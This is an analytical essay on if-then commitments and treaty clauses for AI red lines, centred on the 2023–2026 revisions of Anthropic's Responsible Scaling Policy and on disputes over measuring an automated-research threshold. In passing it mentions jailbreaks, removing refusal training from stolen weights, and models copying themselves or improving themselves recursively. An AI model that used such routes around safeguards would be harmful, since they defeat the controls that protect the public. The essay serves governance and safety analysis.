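# If-then commitments as a treaty form for AI red lines

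## What an if-then commitment is and what a treaty clause of this form must contain

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a stated way if a stated event occurs. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the event is usually the discovery that a model can do something dangerous, and the response is some mix of stronger safeguards, notification, restriction or a halt to the work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have written such promises into their own policies since 2023. Several researchers now propose that states make them to one another by treaty.

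The standard wording comes from Holden Karnofsky's September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." A second sentence adds that the developer will, if needed, delay deployment (release for use) or development so that the mitigations are ready in time. Without that commitment to delay, a developer with unfinished safeguards could proceed anyway and simply report that they were late.

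The idea slightly predates the term "if-then commitment". In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on what they called responsible scaling policies, and the AI company Anthropic adopted the first one that September. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked the other large AI companies to make "if-then" commitments to cover the period before regulation was ready. They also asked governments for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. In December 2024, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* listed six capabilities that might warrant a commitment, including help with weapons, large-scale hacking and the automation of AI research. A year later, twelve companies had published safety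 policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Triggers and red lines

The trigger is the event that brings the duty into force. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire, and most companies call it a threshold. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, which developers judge with structured tests called evaluations. A behaviour trigger depends on something an AI system has done, such as breaking into a computer, whether in testing or in use.

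A red line is a capability or behaviour that the parties say must never occur. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell of Berkeley and eight co-authors separate forbidden uses, which constrain people, from forbidden behaviours, which constrain the system whatever its user asks for. They want forbidden behaviours to be clearly defined, obviously unacceptable and the same everywhere, and they admit that some of their examples do not meet these criteria. One such example is "advising on weapons of mass destruction", because what counts as effective advice depends on who is asking and what they already know.

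A red line names an event but leaves the response open, so it is only part of an if-then commitment. A capability trigger can fire before anyone is harmed, but it is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A behaviour trigger fires only after the behaviour has occurred, which gives investigators an event to examine.

### A worked example

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper works through the example of biological weapons. Few people have the skill to make one. He cites an estimate given to the US Congress that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser might multiply that number. So he sets the trigger at a model whose interactive advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

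His notes define most of the vague terms. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance means, for instance, more than 10 percent. Specifying the user partly resolves the difficulty raised in the World Economic Forum publication, because the trigger no longer varies with who the user is. He leaves "catastrophically damaging" open but gives the losses from Covid-19 as a reference point.

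The response has two parts because there are two ways to get forbidden advice out of a model. A user can "jailbreak" it by finding a pattern of dialogue that gets past its training to refuse. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can also undo the refusal training altogether. A developer may therefore deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

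Measurement is harder because nobody can run the ideal experiment. It would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only textbooks and search engines. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, or have a human expert play the model over a chat channel to find out which steps novices need help with. Most testing in 2024 was simpler and consisted of questions about chemistry and biology.

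An easy test can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but not that it has one. A model that fails a biology exam would be a poor adviser on weapons, but one that passes might not be a good one. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and base a decision on. One example is having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes such a test, there is no practical way left to settle whether it has the capability, and Karnofsky would have developers assume a strong possibility that it does.

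Bengio and colleagues point out that an evaluation can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. The clause therefore needs a safety margin, so that the duty begins when tests suggest that the capability is near. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), with tests at every fourfold increase. A wide margin also imposes the duty on models that pose no danger, and better tests would allow a narrower one.

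### Why parties who disagree might both sign

The main argument for the form is that rival states can accept it without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. One state may expect the weapons capability, and therefore the safeguards, next year, while the other thinks the capability will never come and expects to do little more than run the tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes the same point about governments, noting that experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude and that a commitment of this kind settles who acts and how without a forecast.

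An if-then commitment spares the parties from having to agree on when a dangerous capability will arrive, but they still have to agree that it would be dangerous, and they can now disagree about whether it has arrived. A sceptic who signed because they expected to give up little has a strong reason to contest a test result that triggers the commitment.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced during 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, describes a "grey zone" in *responsible scaling policy v3* (February 2026), in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but still cannot convince anyone else that it is high. He thinks the zone may be vast, and that it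 was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous.

The wording of the treaty clause determines what happens in the grey zone. If the duty begins when someone has shown that a model can do X, everything in the zone carries on as before, but if it begins when the developer can no longer show that the model cannot do X, everything in the zone stops. Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof, which points to the second wording. That wording is safer but much more expensive, which a sceptical government would notice.

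Karnofsky himself thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting to them as they happen may work better than a promise made years earlier.

### Two kinds of "if"

Karnofsky's formula has one "if", but many actual commitments have two. The first is that a model can do X. The second is that rivals accept the same restraint, or at least that none of them is about to pull ahead. A developer can test for the first condition on its own machines, but to check the second it has to know what its competitors are building and how well they guard it.

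Confusion between the two has already caused disagreement, and the text of the 2024 paper gives some support to both sides. Its formula promises delay "if needed" and does not mention rivals, but a later passage suggests that voluntary commitments include a way out if a less careful competitor gets close to building something more capable. When Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *responsible scaling policy v3* quoted the formula back at him. The commenter thought it would be odd to read into it a silent "unless other groups are not also delaying".

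The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states the second condition explicitly. The company promises certain delays only if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. In principle, a treaty can do better, because each party is assured by the others' promises and the text can provide that no state is bound until the states that matter have joined. After that, the condition on other parties remains mainly as a right to withdraw.

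### The parts of a clause

A treaty clause of this form needs a trigger, a method of measurement, a judge, a required response, a deadline, a resumption condition, an escape clause and a way to amend it. Company policies supply models for some of these. All twelve in METR's survey have provisions for accountability and updating, and nine define capability thresholds. METR's list of nine common elements does not include resumption conditions or escape clauses.

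It is hard to make a trigger both precise and relevant. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed over red lines for autonomous research, and one observed that making a line more concrete makes it less relevant to the risk that motivated it. Companies have mostly chosen vague triggers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based, and Karnofsky complains of phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave testers to decide what to test. A company can accept such a phrase because it both writes and interprets it. Two rival states would each interpret it in their own favour, so a treaty has to name the tests, or at least a body that chooses them.

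Who judges whether a threshold has been reached matters more when the required response is more burdensome. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, relays the company's own account that it had a reason not to declare a higher threshold reached, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, who worked on the company's threshold assessments, does not think its judgments were unreasonable, but he reports feeling enormous pressure. A government judging its own leading company would be in much the same position, with national as well as commercial advantage at stake.

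If the required response is a halt, the clause must specify whether that means training, deployment or both. In METR's survey, nine policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, and the two lists of companies differ. A treaty clause also needs a calendar date, which Karnofsky's formula does not, because it requires the safeguards to be in place before release. A treaty binds states, but a company usually holds the model, so the test result must go from the company to a national regulator, and perhaps to the other parties, before anyone with legal authority orders a response. The model may be in use throughout. The regulator must also have the power to give the order. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), outlines a domestic system in which governments register models and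 training runs above set levels of compute or capability, regulators adopt globally aligned requirements, and access to world markets depends on a country's rules meeting them.

In the weapons example, work resumes once the safeguards are in place. Resumption is much harder to arrange when nobody knows which safeguards would be enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty altogether once it has achieved its purpose. For a cap on training compute, Finke suggests a five-year agreement during which a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the cap for two years or end it. Finke adds that a limit on capabilities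 might not need such conditions, because it would track the danger directly, but nobody has yet specified capability levels that parties could not evade.

Escape clauses differ in what a party must do to use them. The mildest version lets a developer stop complying if a non-participant is close to overtaking it. METR's 2023 wording was stricter: the developer first had to exhaust other ways of preventing the risk, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would alarm anyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw over "extraordinary events" with three months' notice. For AI, Finke would set the notice period at four months, about the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre so far. Finke reasons that this would let signatories respond before an outsider caught up.

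Even if a treaty leaves out the escape clause, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw in narrow cases after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks that a non-signatory on course to overtake the signatories would be a likely case. That seems doubtful, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators of an AI treaty will have discussed this possibility at length.

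The last part is an amendment procedure, which a treaty of this kind would need early because tests go out of date within a model generation or two. Anthropic can change its policy when its chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose a change and the board approves it, after consulting the trust that helps govern the company. States would need one another's consent, and a party that expects to reach the trigger soon has a motive to withhold it. One way around this is to specify the capability in the treaty and let a technical body revise the tests, though that body would then hold much of the judge's power.

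## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. The company records the changes in each version, so readers can follow individual triggers and duties across three years. The policy began with an implied promise to stop training if safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that promise, arguing that it made sense only if other companies matched it.

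### How the first version worked

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of measures against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to models with more dangerous abilities, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it defined these two levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards models at those levels would need.

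Anthropic specified tests in advance to determine when a model needed the next level. It promised to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of improvements made once the main training was over. The fourfold interval fits inside the sixfold buffer below the danger level. If tests show that a model is at least a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level, the company can scale up fourfold before testing again, and the new model will still be at least a factor of 1.5 below it (6 ÷ 4). This works only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly with compute and testers can tell how far a model is from the danger level.

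Anthropic had to pause training if the safeguards were not ready in time, although this duty was partly implicit. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes the company's statement that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling gets ahead of compliance. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with stronger language, describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could do catastrophic damage unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

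A footnote also contained an escape clause. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the original wording let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help with the defence.

Anthropic expected to need help with the higher levels. It hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the test results would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It also recognised that one company probably could not provide some later safeguards, such as reliable protection against misuse by states, and hoped governments would be helping by then. The hardest parts of this unilateral promise therefore depended on cooperation that nobody had agreed to.

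### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

After a year Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. On the web page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without first amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- Some of its tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step.
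- Its tests in one domain were not built to establish the sixfold buffer, because no available technique could predict it with confidence.

Anthropic judged the added risk minimal in each case, and none of the lapses looks serious. The remedies matter more for treaty drafters. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how capabilities would develop. These changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing requirements it had missed, and an outsider would have had trouble telling whether the changes were justified or just convenient for the company.

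The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for two larger changes in version 2.0. One concerned autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, which Anthropic demoted from a trigger for stricter safeguards to a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically raise the safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some trigger in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

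Anthropic also gave up the prespecified tests. It now had to make an affirmative case, using the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change gave the company more discretion, since an outsider can check a test score more easily than an argument. But it also moved the burden of proof onto the developer, because Anthropic had to apply the stricter safeguards if it could no longer argue that a model was safely below a threshold.

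Version 2.0 had a much wider escape clause. Under the wording GovAI quotes, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. A company is much more likely to have a competitor with weaker safeguards than to face a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, most of the policy therefore depended on what other companies did.

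In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each undefined level by the time it built models of the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and that it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 without showing that any model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, which put them in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says it took the precautionary course in such cases. This is how the burden of proof was meant to work under the 2024 wording.

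The most visible safeguards were classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Others included access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic's published security plans had included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the model weights, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic says the measures as a whole proved feasible at reasonable cost.

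Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it came due. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, removed all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but it is less convincing coming from the company that had to build the defences.

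Direct evidence on whether the models were dangerous came later. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial was fairly close to the ideal experiment Karnofsky described, with a harmless task in place of the weapon, and its result suggests that the safeguards may have been introduced before they were needed.

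The result does not settle the matter, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect. It also arrived about nine months after the activation, when developers already had newer models. Anthropic similarly complains that laboratory studies in general take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

Waiting for proof would therefore have meant making every decision about a model after its successor was in use. Acting without proof was tolerable because the required response was not very burdensome. If the response had been a halt, Anthropic would have stopped training for nine months to await a study that found no significant effect. Drafters of a treaty that pairs a precautionary trigger with a halt have to account for that kind of delay.

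The activation also did little to persuade others to act. Some companies adopted similar classifiers, but Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for action by the rest of the industry or governments.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026: the zone of ambiguity had weakened its public case that the risks were high, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. As an example of such a requirement, it cited SL5, the highest security standard defined by the research organisation RAND. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have set easily met safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

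Instead it used a table to separate, for each capability threshold, the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The two differ widely at the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model reaches if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on them. It recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more dangerous, which would probably require security at about RAND's SL4, one level below the top.

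Anthropic removed the language about not training or deploying dangerous models. GovAI also notes that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the list without explanation.

Anthropic's main new duty is to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report. An outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop the company from going ahead.

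Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". In version 3.1 of the policy, published five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

### Duties that depend on competitors

An appendix to the current policy keeps a conditional version of the old promise, in three scenarios.

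| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
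| General upleveling | A competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, with no duty to delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model's help with biological weapons, however effective, creates no duty to delay under this appendix.

The scenarios also leave a large gap. If several companies are close together and one is careless, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, so it owes no delay. This probably describes the industry today. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

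When Anthropic is in the lead, its duty to delay ends if it makes its safety case or if it stops believing that its lead is significant. In the second case, work may resume because a rival has caught up, even though the safety problem is unsolved. If every developer adopted the same appendix, a careful industry would tend to stay careful, since no company could cite a less careful rival as a reason to go ahead. But companies in a careless industry would have no reason to improve, because each would be waiting for evidence about the others.

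GovAI points out that the policy's default has reversed. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors failed to match them. It now starts from modest safeguards and adds to them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would lead to similar behaviour if Anthropic had perfect information about competitors, but it expects that it will often lack this information. The old rule would then have kept the stronger safeguards in place, whereas the current one does not call for them.

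### Restraint outside the policy

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It was apparently still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing newer on the policy page than a risk report from August. More changes may be coming, as Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

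Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

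Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called proactive, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The halt was real, but it had no trigger, and the only condition for resuming was the company's own satisfaction, so no competitor or government could have relied on it in advance.

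Anthropic announced a small if-then commitment at the same time. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Deciding whether a model advances the frontier still takes some judgement, but the waiting period is exact and the commitment does not depend on what competitors do. The period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommended. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself in earnest, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days.

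### Whether Anthropic's reasons hold up

Some of the criticism of version 3.0 concerns trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique published soon after, asks how far the company broke its promises and benefited from people who had acted on them. A commenter on Karnofsky's *responsible scaling policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky had written at the start of that piece that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments, though he granted that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was binding.

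The escape clauses support his reading of the text, at least from October 2024 onward. The 2023 clause was much narrower and would not have covered an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards. GovAI adds that Anthropic did nothing to correct the impression that the promise was firm.

The collective-action argument is that a careful developer who stops alone lets those with the weakest protections set the pace, and loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others. GovAI agrees that the problem is real. Yet the argument rests on a forecast, since Anthropic says the situation "has not yet arisen". It also omits what a pause might achieve. GovAI suggests that if a leading company had halted its own work, that would have been a credible sign of serious danger and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. A Risk Report in which a company calls the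 risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment would not have that effect.

The delay of November 2026 shows that Anthropic was able to hold back alone for six weeks, days after its shares began trading, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any unilateral halt is self-defeating. But six weeks is much shorter than a halt that lasts until someone solves a security problem RAND considers currently impossible. Anthropic also adopted 14 days, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90, which suggests that the company will accept much less restraint alone than it thinks desirable.

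Anthropic's other argument, which GovAI also relays, is that burdensome responses gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold met. The record is thin but consistent with this. In May 2025 the response was manageable, and Anthropic acted without proof that the threshold had been met. By February 2026 it found it increasingly difficult to rule out the threshold for automating research, and said that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. It still concluded that its newest model had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold and the accompanying duty to make an affirmative case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

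In November 2026, Anthropic declared the new automated-research threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. This threshold carried a milder response, but that does not fully explain the declaration, because the models had also improved a great deal by then. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

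Weakening the response is an odd way to address this incentive, because the trigger was worth having only for the response it set off. The obvious alternative is to keep the response and let someone else decide whether the threshold has been reached. Anthropic objects that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. GovAI answers that the company will in effect be "grading its own homework" until such organisations exist, and that a promise to work with them would help create them.

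Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked the update at first but warmed to it later. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly, as it did. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow in practice. That seems right, but their comparison assumes that Anthropic had to be its own judge. They also think Anthropic could, without much sacrifice, have kept more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

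### Is this an argument for a treaty?

Taken at face value, the collective-action reason implies that rules should bind everyone, and Anthropic draws this conclusion itself. Its policy recommends that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. GovAI thinks Anthropic has lobbied for stronger regulation less than this reasoning implies it should, though it wrote this in March 2026, before Amodei's two essays.

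Domestic law would be enough if all the competitors who mattered were in one country, but Anthropic's leadership does not believe they are. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. With competitors abroad, a US law that slowed American companies would recreate Anthropic's problem between countries, and only an agreement between governments would address it.

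But Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits he expects from it. A treaty could make a pause more feasible, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a pause is undesirable even if everyone joins. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

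A treaty would have the same zone of ambiguity. Anthropic knew its models better than any foreign inspector could and was free to test them, yet it still could not establish whether they had crossed the biological threshold. It had expected such a moment to bring governments together, but that largely did not happen. If a treaty required its parties to agree after the event that the trigger had been met, they would face the same difficulty with less information and more suspicion.

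Any government could also use Anthropic's reasoning to justify leaving a treaty, by claiming that its own restraint makes the world less safe if a less careful rival continues development. To test that claim, the other parties would need the information about rivals that Anthropic says it often lacks, so the treaty would have to provide for collecting it.

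## Anthropic's automated-research threshold and the dispute over measuring it

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay now depend on one capability trigger, which is met when AI automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up. The company has worded this trigger five ways since October 2024. METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk with access to private data, so there is an unusually full record of a developer trying to apply a hard-to-measure trigger.

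### Five wordings in two years

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It said that rapid, unpredictable progress might outrun its ability to evaluate new risks, and that a model that could automate AI research might be an early sign that models would soon automate research in other fields.

In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels so that it could specify the safeguards each one required. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

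By February 2026, Anthropic found the lower level increasingly difficult to rule out, though it judged that its newest model had not reached it. Version 3.0 replaced that level, which Anthropic's models were approaching, with a test similar to the higher level, of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers then noticed that the new phrase could mean a doubling either in the rate at which models improve or in what each researcher gets done. Anthropic specified the first meaning in April, in version 3.1.

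The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which good ideas become scarce enough to halve the pace of progress, but AI tools restore it. AI has then doubled the rate compared with a world without it, even though the models improve no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the slowdown from other causes might go on cancelling the gain from AI. It wants the trigger to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI builds better AI at a growing pace, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

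Under the July text, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if all of the following hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
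- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

### Doubling progress and doubling output

The policy uses effective compute to illustrate a doubled rate, and METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the term exactly. The effective scale-up between an early model and a later, better one is the factor by which developers would have had to multiply the early model's compute to match the later model, using the algorithms of the time and about three months to adapt them.

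In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold effective scale-up. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, which requires an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). An 18-fold scale-up is twice the normal ninefold, but it amounts to only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

Researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to achieve this. If compute still triples each year, algorithmic improvement has to supply the remaining factor of 27, which normally takes three years. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and AI does not automatically give them more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic improvement rises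 with the square root of labour. Applying this rule to Anthropic's example gives the following figures.

| Research labour, relative to normal | Year's gain in algorithms | Effective scale-up | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1× |
| 2× | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.2× |
| 4× | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5× |
| 9× | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2× |

These figures are for the start of an acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up a doubled pace takes more and more labour. Her rough guess, which she calls very uncertain, is that Anthropic would need a tenfold increase today. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold from internal models.

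The distinction had already affected one of Anthropic's judgements. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the model Claude Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower because developers tend to overestimate such gains. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the document Anthropic published with the model, the company held that even a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace of progress. It therefore judged that the model had not met the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

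Two states that agreed to act when AI made research "twice as fast" could have very different triggers in mind. On Cotra's assumptions, one would act when AI had doubled its researchers' labour and the other would wait for a ninefold increase.

### METR's review of the February 2026 report

Anthropic's first Risk Report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report, using additional non-public material from Anthropic and private information from an earlier review.

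The argument used AI research as a proxy for other fields because Anthropic understands AI research best. If Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it was unlikely to automate research in other fields. Anthropic could not use its tests of autonomous work to show that the model fell short of this standard, because most of the tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. It relied instead on a survey of its own staff.

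METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poor framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's more basic objection was that AI might substantially speed up research well before it could replace anyone, a possibility left out of Anthropic's argument.

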